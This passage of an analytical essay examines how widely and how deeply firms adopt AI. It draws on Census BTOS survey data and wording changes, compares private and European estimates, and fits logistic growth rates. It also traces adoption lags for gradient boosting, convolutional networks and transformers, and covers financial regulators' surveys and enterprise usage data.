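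The second change followed an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. From October 19 the BTOS therefore asked firms whether they had used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)".

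The programmer Simon Willison gives all three versions of the question in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). They show that the Bureau also replaced its examples, which were mostly methods, such as machine learning and voice recognition, with uses, such as "SI-powered forecasting or pricing". Any shift in the answers could therefore come from the new examples as well as the new name.

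The share hardly changed. It fell from 24.6% to 24.2% in the first survey with the new wording, then rose to 25.0% in the next. With 20,000 responses, sampling error alone gives a margin of about half a point either way at 90% confidence, so the small fall could be due to chance.

Comparing each panel with itself is a better test of whether the new wording raised the share. The Bureau scheduled the previous sample to end on July 26, so the first panel to see the new wording had also been the first panel in the new sample, twelve weeks earlier. The share of its firms using AI rose from 21.8% then to 24.2% in October. The next panel's share rose from 22.4% to 25.0%. Not every firm in a panel answers both times, but increases of about two and a half points in twelve weeks are close to the trend before the change.

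### Large firms and Apollo's chart

Large firms use AI most. Willison averaged the six surveys up to October 4, 2026, and found these shares:

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1% |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1% |
| 1 to 4 | 23.3% |

Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, AI use varies little with size, and firms with four or fewer employees are slightly more likely to use it than those with 5 to 19. Allen cites other research that found young firms, which are often small, to be active users. AI use has also begun to rise among the smallest firms, though in May the Census Bureau found no significant change since December among firms with fewer than 20 employees, and fewer than 20% of those with four or fewer used AI.

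Industry makes at least as much difference as size. In the Bureau's spring figures, 39.7% of firms in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14% of retailers. About 17% of retailers expected to be using it within six months.

A year earlier, AI use had seemed to be falling among large firms. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of BTOS data titled *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*. In Willison's reconstruction, the share of firms with 250 or more employees that used AI peaked at around 14% in July and fell to about 12% in August.

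Part of this dip may have come from the survey. The Bureau switched to a new sample on July 14, 2025, so the last points on the chart come from different firms than most of the climb does. Allen's figures also imply that only about 440 firms of this size answer each survey, which gives a margin of error of about 2.6 points at an adoption rate of 13%. Apollo's chart averaged six surveys, which cuts the margin to about one point, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the whole dip. Allen also finds that adoption among all firms had slowed in the second quarter of 2025, so some of the pause may have been real.

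The decline in Apollo's chart didn't last. The old survey question ended a few weeks after the chart appeared, so the chart's line can't be extended. But under the broader question, the share of large firms using AI rose from around 30% in early 2026 to 40.7% in October.

### Why the estimates run from 18% to nearly 90%

Allen's note compares three American estimates from the end of 2025. The BTOS found that 18% of firms used AI. The Real-Time Population Survey, a survey of individuals, found that 41% of the workforce used generative AI for their jobs. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, a survey of senior executives, found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI.

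All three could be right. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with ten employees each and one firm with 990, and only the large firm uses AI. Then 1% of firms have adopted AI. But the large firm employs 990 of the 1,980 workers, so adoption weighted by employment is 50%. If one in ten of the large firm's employees uses AI, a survey of all workers would find that 5% use it.

The real economy is similarly lopsided. According to Allen, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but provide only 27% of jobs, while firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% and provide 56% of jobs.

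These differences seem to explain less than a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78%, though Allen suspected they explained a considerable share. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, finds that weighting the BTOS answers by employment raises the share from 18% to 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points.

Much of the remaining difference is probably due to who answers the survey. An executive is more likely than an accounts clerk to know about an AI project in another department. Allen also suggests that executives may feel pressure to report using AI, while people who answer the BTOS may still take its question to mean substantial use. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) also surveyed executives, in four countries, and similarly found that 69% of firms use AI.

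"AI" also means different things in different surveys. In the Atlanta survey, 78% of the labour force works at firms that use AI of any kind, but 54% works at firms that use large language models. So about a quarter works at firms that use only other kinds of AI, presumably including older machine learning such as demand forecasting.

The worker survey's estimate is harder to reconcile with the BTOS. If 32% of employees work at firms that report using AI, but 41% of workers use it for their jobs, then at least 9% of workers use it somewhere that doesn't report it. Some may work in places that the BTOS leaves out, such as government offices, and others may use a chatbot without telling anyone. Allen thinks such "shadow AI" is no longer a major reason for the differences between surveys, because so many executives now say that their firms use AI. That is a fair point about the Atlanta survey,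 but it does little to explain the BTOS's low figure.

Estimates from outside government vary just as much. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) compares the BTOS with a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey and an index compiled by Ramp. Germany's statistics office, Destatis, reported in November that more than one in three companies use artificial intelligence in 2026 (*Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026).

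| Source | Whose use | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS (Kent Applied) | US firms with employees, each counted once | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | 24.6%, early October 2026 |
| Destatis | German firms with ten or more employees | Use of AI technologies | 37%, 2026 |
| Ramp (Benaich) | Businesses in Ramp's transaction data | A payment for an AI product during the month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
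| McKinsey (Benaich) | Organisations of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90%, May and June 2026 |

McKinsey's test is almost the same as the Census Bureau's current one, since both count AI use in even one business function, so the difference in results must come mainly from who is surveyed. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, and McKinsey weights answers by each country's share of world output rather than by its number of firms. But size doesn't fully explain the difference, because only 37% of American firms with 250 or more employees reported using AI in the spring. People who answer a consulting firm's questions about AI may also be unusually interested in it.

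Ramp tracks what more than 85,000 businesses on its platform pay for, which avoids the confused or boastful answers a survey can get. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that the index misses free tools and AI features built into other software. The index can also overstate use, because a forgotten subscription counts as adoption for as long as the firm keeps paying. The same article says that "more than half of all businesses" pay for AI, but the data cover only Ramp's customers, and a business that manages its spending through a newish online platform is probably keener on software than most.

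The change in the Census question allows a rough check of Kharazian's claim that the survey undercounts AI use. In December 2025 his index was 46.6%, while the new BTOS question gave about 18% and the old one would have given about 10%. The wording therefore explains roughly 8 points of the 37-point gap between his index and the old question, and most of the rest presumably comes from which firms each source covers.

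Germany's exclusion of firms with fewer than ten employees is unlikely to explain its higher figure, because in Willison's figures the smallest American firms are about as likely to use AI as those with 10 to 49 employees. The short window of the BTOS may be part of the reason, since a firm that uses AI once a month would often have to answer no. German firms may also use AI more.

Finland is further ahead, with 55% of enterprises using AI in 2026, up 17 percentage points in a year. Among enterprises with at least 100 employees, the share was 83%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI* reports a Eurobarometer survey in which 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies across the European Union used AI or "algorithmic management", though mostly in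 a limited and experimental way. Small firms lag behind larger ones in every European country that Colajanni (2026) examines in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*.

### How fast the share is rising

With a ceiling of 100%, the logistic curve has a convenient property. The odds of adoption, meaning the share of firms that use AI divided by the share that don't, grow at the constant rate r. Two points are then enough to find r:

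r = [ln(s2 / (1 − s2)) − ln(s1 / (1 − s1))] / (t2 − t1)

For the broader BTOS question, s1 is 0.173 and s2 is 0.246, measured 0.88 years apart. The log odds are −1.565 and −1.120, so r is 0.445 / 0.88, or about 0.50 per year. This means the odds grow by about 65% a year. If this rate continued, half of American firms would use AI by the end of 2028 and 90% by the spring of 2033.

The same calculation for the other series gives similar rates:

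| Series | First share | Latest share | r per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, old question (Tabarrok) | 3.7%, September 2023 | About 10%, late 2025 | About 0.5 |
| BTOS, broader question (Kent Applied) | 17.3%, November 2025 | 24.6%, October 2026 | 0.50 |
| Ramp's index (Ramp, Benaich) | 46.6%, December 2025 | 55.9%, September 2026 | 0.50 |
| Germany (Destatis) | 26%, 2025 | 37%, 2026 | 0.51 |
| Finland (Statistics Finland) | 38%, 2025 | 55%, 2026 | 0.69 |

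Four of the five rates are nearly the same, although the latest shares range from 10% to 56%. This may be partly luck, since each rate is calculated from only two data points, but it suggests that Ramp and the Census Bureau disagree about how far along the adoption curve firms are. On these numbers, Ramp's customers are a little under three years ahead of the average American firm.

At a rate of 0.5, a technology takes about four and a half years to go from a quarter of its potential users to three quarters. That is fast. The video recorder, the faster of Hall's two household examples, took nearly ten years. The comparison is imperfect, because households differ from firms and buying a recorder is a bigger step than opening a chatbot. Still, breadth of use is rising too quickly to support the argument that slow adoption means the singularity is distant.

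The forecast for 2033 is much less certain than the measured pace, because both of its assumptions are doubtful. Even within the past year, the rate rose from 0.32 between mid-November and early May to 0.71 between early May and early October. The share would reach 90% in 2037 at the slower rate and in mid-2031 at the faster one. The new sample of firms was introduced during the faster period, but it probably didn't cause the acceleration. A change in the kind of firm surveyed should have affected the share at once, and the share was only 0.3 points higher in the first survey of the new sample than in the last survey of the old one.

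The share at which adoption will level off is even less certain. Statistics Finland also asks firms about older software, and their answers offer some guidance. In 2026, 63% used an enterprise resource planning system, which combines records such as orders, stock and accounts, and 59% used software for managing customer relationships, though both kinds have been on sale for decades. AI may prove more widely useful than either. In the Finnish sector that covers publishing and information services, 96% of enterprises already use it.

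If a tenth of respondents keep answering that they don't know whether their firm uses AI, the BTOS can't show more than about 90% of firms using it, even if all of them do. The undercount could grow as software companies build AI into ordinary products, because a firm's owner may no longer notice it.

Two points can't determine the ceiling, since a curve with a ceiling of 50% also passes exactly through the two BTOS figures. On that curve r is 0.69, adoption is already at its midpoint, and growth is about to slow down. The two curves will be hard to tell apart at first. For October 2027, the curve with the 100% ceiling gives 35% and the one with the 50% ceiling gives 33%. A year later they give 47% and 40%, a difference the survey could easily detect.

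Firms' own plans help somewhat to predict AI use over shorter periods. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares the share of firms expecting to use AI with the share using it six months later. In 2023, firms' expectations implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%. Later, adoption exceeded expectations for a while. By the end of 2025 the forecasts were nearly right. Just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Accurate six-month forecasts don't necessarily mean that firms can predict whether they will want AI in 2033.

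### Workers, computers and the internet

The best-known comparison between AI and earlier technologies covers people, not firms. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who produced the Real-Time Population Survey, measured how fast each technology spread after its first mass-market product. They found that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer. When they also counted use at home, it had spread faster than the personal computer or the internet.

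Generative AI spread that fast partly because it ran on computers and internet connections that most offices already had, and often came in a free version. An office that wanted personal computers in the early 1980s had to buy machines and find someone who could run them. The comparison is also weak evidence about firms' decisions, since an employee can start using a chatbot long before the employer has decided anything about it. Generative AI's spread at work has matched the personal computer's, which is impressive, but economies have absorbed that pace before.

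Use by workers has also been less steady than use by firms. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) reports that the share of workers using generative AI at work rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 40.5% in the third quarter, the first drop since late 2024. Brown has found no explanation for the drop and warns against inferring a trend from one quarter. The BTOS share kept rising over the same summer. A firm counts as a user if anyone there uses AI for something, so the share of workers could fall for some time while the share of firms rises, if people try AI and drop it but their employers keep using it. A logistic curve can only rise, so if the decline continues, it will be the wrong model for workers even if it still fits firms.

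## How long does a machine-learning method take to reach ordinary firms?

Most surveys of AI use count a firm once, whether it runs a twenty-year-old fraud model or a chatbot released last month. The share of firms using AI can therefore rise quickly even if most individual methods spread slowly. Measuring how fast methods spread requires tracking each one separately, from the first paper to ordinary use.

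A method can reasonably be said to be in common use once a tenth of firms in a broad national survey use it, since Griliches used the same 10% threshold to date the arrival of hybrid corn. Transformers reached that level in at most 8 years, while convolutional networks, the classic deep-learning method for images, have not reached it after 37. National surveys don't name gradient boosting in their questions, so it needs a weaker test, which is whether it accounts for a large share of AI use in an industry that regulators have surveyed. It met that test within 23 years.

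### Three methods from paper to common use

Jerome Friedman, a statistician at Stanford, published gradient boosting in 2001. It built on AdaBoost, a method from the mid-1990s that gives extra weight to the cases that earlier models got wrong. The Russian search engine Yandex, one of the first very large products to use gradient boosting, began ranking pages with it in 2009. Many analysts in other companies adopted it after 2014, when Tianqi Chen released XGBoost, a free and much faster program. The competition site Kaggle published 29 winning solutions in 2015, and 17 of them used XGBoost.

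The best evidence of common use comes from finance. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, gradient boosting accounted for 32% of the AI uses that firms reported, more than any other type of model. The lag of 23 years is an upper limit, because the method may have become common in finance years earlier.

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere else. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten zip codes, and by 1998 a system based on this work was reading several million bank cheques a day. The networks were too weak for most other images until 2012, when three researchers in Toronto entered one in the ImageNet contest, which tested programs on photographs of a thousand kinds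 of object. Its five best guesses missed the correct label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The Toronto team had fast graphics chips and over a million labelled photographs, neither of which LeCun had in 1989.

Convolutional networks are still uncommon in ordinary firms. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 6% of businesses with ten or more employees were using machine learning to process images in June 2026. The share using convolutional networks is probably lower, because some of these businesses presumably use transformers, which can also process images.

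Researchers at Google published the transformer in June 2017 as a method for translation. Google began using a transformer called BERT to interpret search queries in October 2019, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the UK government's 2025 survey, *AI Adoption Research*, 80% of businesses neither used AI nor planned to, and 5% only planned to, which leaves about 15% using it. Of the businesses using AI, 85% used it to process language or generate text, which is about 13% of all businesses. A few may have used older language software, but the government attributes that 85% share to ready-made generative tools.

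| Method | First paper | Early large product | Common use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 2001 | Yandex's search ranking, 2009 | 32% of AI uses in UK finance, 2024 | At most 23 years |
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | Cheque reading, 1990s | Not yet: at most 6% of UK firms with ten or more employees, 2026 | More than 37 years |
| Transformers | 2017 | Google's search engine, 2019 | About 13% of UK businesses, 2025 | At most 8 years |

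The starting dates are debatable. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural network that learned to predict the next word in a text, as today's language models do. Counted from that paper, neural language models took 22 years to become common, almost exactly as long as gradient boosting. Bengio's network was much too small to write a usable email, so 2017 is probably the better starting date for the method that firms bought. But the resulting lag of 8 years leaves out a long period when researchers had the basic idea and could do little with it.

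### Surveys that ask about particular techniques

In 2018 the US Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey asked 850,000 firms about five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. Kristina McElheran and colleagues analysed the answers in *AI Adoption in America* and found that fewer than 6% of firms used any of the five. Most very large firms used at least one, and the share was just over 18% when firms were weighted by employment.

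Five years later, the BTOS found that only 3.7% of firms used AI. It's very unlikely that firms had stopped using AI in the meantime. The BTOS asked only about the previous two weeks, and it didn't give a list of technologies, which would probably remind a warehouse owner that self-driving carts count as AI.

O'Reilly, the publisher of Naimat's report, surveyed people who attended its data and AI conferences or read its material on these subjects. According to BigDATAwire's *It's Still Early Days for Machine Learning Adoption* (2018), more than 11,400 people answered in June 2018, and 51% said their organisations had had machine-learning models in production for at least two years. That is more than eight times the Census figure from the same year, but O'Reilly's respondents were much keener on the technology. Even so, 49% had no model in production. So about half of these keen organisations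 had started by mid-2016, roughly twenty years after boosting and support vector machines appeared.

The later O'Reilly surveys seem to show adoption doubling and then halving:

| Survey | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Models in production for at least two years | 51% |
| 2019 | "Mature" adoption | 27% |
| 2020 | Using AI for analysis or in production | More than half |
| 2021 | AI projects in production | 26% |
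| 2022 | AI projects in production | 26% |

The figures for 2019 and 2020 come from an O'Reilly press release (2020), which presents the difference as growth. *AI Adoption in the Enterprise 2022* (Loukides, 2022) describes the 2021 results as surprisingly similar to 2020's. Both statements can be true only if the fall from "more than half" to 26% comes mainly from a difference in definition, since the 2020 figure also included organisations that used AI only for analysis.

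The two figures of 26% are easier to compare, though O'Reilly had changed the other answer options in between, and the share of organisations not using AI rose from 13% to 31%. O'Reilly's *As Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Plateaus, Organizations Must Ensure Value* (2022) warned of a possible "AI winter", a period in which funding dries up. Loukides didn't expect one, and suspected that AI was "disappearing into the walls" as companies bought it inside other products without noticing. The survey closed ten months before the release of ChatGPT, so the plateau was a poor guide to later adoption.

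Methods were also still spreading inside organisations that already had AI in production. The share of them using AutoML, software that builds and tunes models automatically, rose from 49% to 67% in one year. A survey that only counted adopters would not have shown this increase. These organisations also used old and new methods together. Of them, 63% used TensorFlow, a software library for deep learning, and 63% used scikit-learn, which mostly contains older methods such as regression and decision trees.

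In the 2020 survey, deep learning was the most popular technique among organisations still evaluating AI, at 55%. Among mature users, it was supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), at 73%. This may mean that deep learning was becoming more widely used, or that newcomers tried the fashionable technique before settling on something simpler. The categories also overlap, because most deep networks in business at the time learned from labelled examples.

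By 2026 the newest methods were the most common in Britain. Among businesses with ten or more employees, the ONS found that 18% used large language models and 16% used AI to create images or other visual content, while 12% used machine learning to process data. That last group should include most users of gradient boosting and regression. But the ONS relies on firms' own reports, so it probably misses some firms that use older methods through a supplier, such as a shop whose card provider screens payments with boosted trees.

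### What banks and insurers use

Financial firms know more about their models than most companies do, because they have to answer to regulators. The Bank of England's 2024 survey covered 118 firms, including 50 British banks and 19 insurers. Transformers ranked next after gradient boosting, with 10% of uses, and random forests and decision trees were close behind. Firms also used linear models, older kinds of neural network, and clustering methods, which group similar cases together.

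The figure for transformers is probably too low, because the same firms said that foundation models, nearly all of which are transformers, made up 17% of their uses of AI. Presumably some firms counted models they had bought as "third-party or proprietary models" instead. Even so, seven years after the transformer appeared, gradient boosting alone accounted for almost twice as many uses as foundation models.

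The Bank of England does not say why the older models remain in use, but the kind of data they work on explains a lot. Banks and insurers keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each customer and columns for things like income, age and past claims. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues tested tree-based models against deep networks on typical tables of about 10,000 rows. The tree-based models still performed better, and they took less computing time.

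Firms also want to know why a model turned a customer down. In the Bank's survey, 81% of the firms using AI had some method for explaining its output. The most popular were feature importance, which ranks the inputs by how much they affect the model's predictions, and Shapley values, which measure how much each input contributed to a single prediction. Both are quick to calculate for trees. With a regression, an analyst can often find the explanation by looking at the weights.

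Firms also used the older models for somewhat more important work. They rated 12% of their foundation-model uses as highly material to the business, compared with 16% of all uses, which implies about 17% of the uses that didn't involve foundation models.

An insurer that used boosted trees in 2024 may well have had the best tool for the job, so it was not necessarily slow to adopt newer methods. But in 2025 a team in Freiburg published TabPFN, a transformer for tables that beat gradient boosting on tables of up to 10,000 rows. If transformers do as well on the much larger tables that banks hold, continued use of boosted trees will start to look like a delay.

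In the regulators' next survey, published in October 2026, generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that 196 firms reported, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). This isn't clear evidence of a rapid takeover, because the figure can't be compared directly with the 17% from 2024. The 2024 figure counted foundation models, and the regulators caution that the two surveys differ in scope and in who responded.

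Even if the comparison were fair, it would not show that firms had switched off their older models. Everything other than foundation models made up 83% of uses in 2024, and everything other than generative AI made up 44% of systems in 2026. If the total grew by a factor of about 1.9 between those years, the number of older models stayed the same. In 2024 the median number of uses per firm was 9, and firms expected it to reach 21 within three years. At that pace, the total would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in two years, and the number of older models would fall by only about 7%. Most of the change in share would then come from firms adding generative AI to what they already had.

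### Late, replaced or unsuitable

A method with few users may still be spreading, may have lost out to a better method, or may never have been useful to most firms. Only a method that is still spreading has an adoption lag, and a single survey isn't enough to identify which methods those are.

On a logistic curve, a late method has a high ceiling and a distant midpoint, while an unsuitable method has a low ceiling. A replaced method doesn't fit the curve, because its share rises and then falls.

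Gradient boosting is a fairly clear case of a method that firms adopted late. In 2001, banks already had tables of data on borrowers and a strong interest in predicting default, and the method suited that problem as well then as it does now. Any bank that kept a worse credit model for another fifteen years probably lost money as a result.

Convolutional networks replaced support vector machines, at least for recognising photographs. The winners of the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011 used support vector machines, but after 2012 nearly every serious entrant used convolutional networks. A shop that never bought a photo tagger built on the older method missed very little and saved the cost of replacing it. Recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, were the leading method in translation for an even shorter time. Google moved its translation service to them in late 2016, and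 its researchers published the transformer the following June.

Replaced methods like these probably explain much of Naimat's impression that most algorithms fade. Each one counts as a failure if we measure adoption method by method. But users of Google's translation service got better translations without having to adopt new software each time the algorithm changed.

For this reason, it helps to count applications as well as methods. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that researchers should study individual applications instead of whole firms, and defines an application as a technology combined with a business function and a purpose. A firm that replaces a support vector machine with a neural network counts as one adopter both before and after the change, so a count of firms misses the replacement. Researchers also need to know the purpose to tell whether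 a firm that lacks a method has a better one for the same job or has no such job. Only four of the 44 recent studies of firms that Castellacci reviewed recorded what the AI was for.

The ONS also notes that not every technology is relevant to every business. An accountant, for example, has no use for guided vehicles. It is less clear how many firms could use image processing. If only a tenth of firms will ever need a machine to inspect parts or read scans, 6% is already more than half of the eventual total, but if half of firms could use one, the method is very late. Nobody has measured how many firms could use it, so the 37 years since LeCun's work on zip codes can't all count as a lag. For the first 23 of those years, the networks also weren't good enough for most images.

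The claim that many methods spread slowly is therefore partly true, but a list of little-used methods would make it look stronger than it is. Gradient boosting is good evidence for the claim, but guided vehicles and support vector machines for photographs are no evidence for it, even though a survey would show low use of both.

### One subscription, several methods

In 2018, firms that used machine learning usually built it themselves. In O'Reilly's survey, more than 80% of the organisations classed as sophisticated users employed a data scientist, and only 2% to 4% of respondents used machine-learning services in the cloud. Many firms now subscribe to a machine-learning service instead. The adopters profiled in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) include a coach company, a small fashion retailer and an outdoor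 play charity that probably would not have hired a data scientist in 2018.

With one subscription to a foundation model, a firm can translate a supplier's letter, sort complaints by subject and read a photographed receipt. These tasks once required separate systems, and a firm had to adopt each one separately. Loukides anticipated this change in early 2022, when he pointed out that a company could install a customer-service product built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, without seeing the settings that specialists tune.

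Surveys that count AI technologies can miss growth in what firms use AI for. Between late 2023 and June 2026, the share of British businesses with ten or more employees that used AI rose from about 12% to 35%. But the average number of AI technologies per user rose only from 1.4 to 1.6, which the ONS interprets as a sign of fairly shallow adoption. That may be right, but a firm that uses a chatbot for several jobs may report just one technology, so the average would stay low even if firms were using AI for many more things.

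Subscriptions also let later methods reach firms faster, because every customer can use a chatbot's new model as soon as the developer switches to it, without another purchase or project. OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, reached paying ChatGPT users on the day of its release in September 2024. Gradient boosting's twenty-year lag is therefore a poor guide to how fast methods spread through subscriptions.

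Agents are harder to adopt, because a firm has to give them access to its systems before they can do much. In the UK government's 2025 survey, only 7% of the businesses using AI had agents, or about 1% of all businesses. A year later, 80% of the 105 financial firms that completed the regulators' full survey had deployed them, according to DIGIT. Much of that gap must come from the kind of firm surveyed. The regulators also define agents broadly, including those that only support a person's decision. Just 2% of the financial firms had agents that could start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement.

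The subscription route is less useful for fraud detection and demand forecasting, which still mostly depend on models trained on a firm's own tables. The UK government found that businesses using machine learning were more likely than other AI users to develop their systems in-house. But financial firms are buying a growing share of their AI from outside suppliers, which provided 17% of the AI uses these firms reported to the Bank of England in 2022, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026.

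A firm that buys a ready-made machine-learning tool may still have a lot of work to do before the tool is useful. Castellacci describes how KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, used an AI assistant sold by the software company SAP on KPMG's own records of past software migrations. KPMG trained no new model and spent most of its effort deciding which of three million documents to give the assistant. Coding errors then fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day. KPMG's competitors could buy the same assistant immediately, but they would have to sort through their own archives before they could use it in the same way.

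## How deeply do firms use AI once they have adopted it?

Few firms put as much work into AI as KPMG did. Most firms that use AI use it in a few departments, mainly for writing and looking things up, and most executives say it has not yet changed their firm's productivity or headcount. About one in five large American companies uses AI in production and expects financial results from it. But use within firms that have already bought AI tools is growing much faster than the number of firms that have them.

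### How much of a firm's work AI reaches

Between November 2025 and early 2026, the BTOS included extra questions about firms' use of AI in 15 business functions, such as finance, customer service and research, according to the US Census Bureau. About 117,000 businesses answered. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three functions or fewer. Since 18% of firms used AI at the time, fewer than 8% of all firms used it in four or more.

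Among firms that used AI, the most common place to use it was sales and marketing (52%), followed by strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). It was least common in production, distribution and sourcing.

The range of tasks was also narrow. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. Two thirds of the firms using AI used it only to assist with tasks that people still did. Of the firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. Just 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI.

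Some employees use AI at firms that don't count themselves as users. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function, so this was true of at least 5% of firms. The 23% employ 41% of the workforce that the BTOS covers. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. The two figures could be consistent only if every employee of those firms used it, so the BTOS probably still misses some use.

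Records kept by the software avoid this problem. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses records from ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI sells to organisations for their staff. OpenAI employs three of the five researchers and paid the other two as contractors. The records show what employees did, but only within this product.

An automated classifier sorted 8.7 million messages into 60 kinds of task. The messages came from 973 organisations and were sent six months after each had bought the product. In a typical week, more than half of the active users did some documentation or technical writing, and nearly half did technical digital work. Many also asked about research, planning, law or tax, but these subjects took up far fewer of the messages, so writing was the main use here too.

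Users worked in many parts of the organisation. At the average customer, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users, executives, founders and partners 9%, and finance staff 5%, though the researchers could not classify many users' job titles. Among active users, early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while executives sent fewer. Chatterji and colleagues did not know how many people each firm employed in each role, so they could not calculate what share of accountants, for example, used the tool.

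### How many large companies depend on it

A firm can use AI in several departments without depending on it. To measure dependence, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses the annual reports that 510 large listed American companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for 2016 to 2025. A program extracted every paragraph containing a term such as "machine learning" or "XGBoost". A language model, GPT-5-mini, then used these paragraphs to score each company from 1 to 5 for each year.

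| Score | What the filing describes | Example | Share of companies, 2022 | Share of companies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No current use of AI | Everest, an insurer | 65.0% | 18.1% |
| 2 | Exploring or preparing to use AI | Best Buy | 8.2% | 15.3% |
| 3 | AI in particular products or processes, without stress on financial results | Fiserv | 21.9% | 45.2% |
| 4 | AI in production, with expected savings or revenue | FedEx | 1.8% | 10.0% |
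| 5 | AI at the core of strategy and financial performance | Meta | 3.1% | 11.4% |

The share of companies with a score of 4 or 5 rose from 5% to 21% in three years. Even so, nearly three quarters of the companies that reported any current activity in 2025 had not got beyond exploration or particular products. (The 2025 shares with scores of 2 and 3 add up to 60.5%, out of 81.9% with any activity.) 

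Half of the technology companies scored 5, and technology companies made up two thirds of all companies with that score. Yu and colleagues say at one point that technology companies also made up two thirds of the companies scoring 4 or 5, but their other figures imply about 47 of 107, or 44%. Outside technology and finance, the share of companies scoring 5 rose from 1% in 2022 to 5.7% in 2025.

The 5.7% figure is probably the better guide to how many ordinary large companies depend on AI, because the scale mixes using AI with selling it. Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on, scored 5 every year. Amphenol, which makes connectors and cables, went from 1 in 2023 to 5 in 2025, presumably because data centres began buying a lot of its products rather than because it had rebuilt its factories around AI.

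The researchers checked the scores by averaging them by industry and comparing the averages with other measures of AI use. The correlation was 0.76 with the BTOS for 2023 and 2024, and 0.87 with Ramp's payment data for 2025. The method therefore ranks industries much as these two sources do, but this is weaker evidence that it scores individual companies correctly or that 11% is the right level.

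Some of the scores look doubtful. Tyson Foods' score fell from 4 in 2023 to 1 in 2024, and the share of financial companies scoring 5 fell from 9.4% to 3.8% between 2024 and 2025. Companies rarely remove a technology from the core of their business within a year, so these drops probably come more from changes in the wording of the filings than from changes in how the companies use AI.

Filings also contain only what a company chooses to disclose. Netflix and Apple scored 1 in all ten years, although machine learning has long chosen which films Netflix recommends. The law forbids materially false statements, which discourages companies from inventing AI projects, but it doesn't require them to describe every internal tool. A company that wants to look modern can also truthfully describe a minor project. Some of the growth since 2022 may therefore come from companies' greater willingness to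 talk about AI.

### Whether use deepens after purchase

Filings change once a year, but OpenAI can measure use every week. Chatterji and colleagues counted output tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the total for all ChatGPT Enterprise customers grew about sevenfold. Among organisations that had bought the product by June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold, so roughly half of the growth came from those earlier customers.

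By comparison, the BTOS share of firms using AI rose by about two fifths in the eleven months to October 2026. A count of adopters would not have shown most of the change in AI use at OpenAI's existing customers.

Token counts are an imperfect measure of how deeply firms use AI, because a model that writes longer answers raises the count even if nobody relies on it more. Growth sped up in early 2026 for all customers, regardless of when they adopted the product. This suggests that a change affecting everyone, such as better models or new features, mattered more than each firm's gradual learning.

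OpenAI's customers are not typical firms either. Among listed American companies, the median ChatGPT Enterprise buyer had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-buyer. Larger buyers used it less per employee.

### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues provide the best evidence on results across ordinary firms, from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Recruiters phoned most of the executives to confirm who they were before adding them to a panel. Central banks sponsored three of the four national surveys. The executives received the questions about AI between November 2025 and January 2026.

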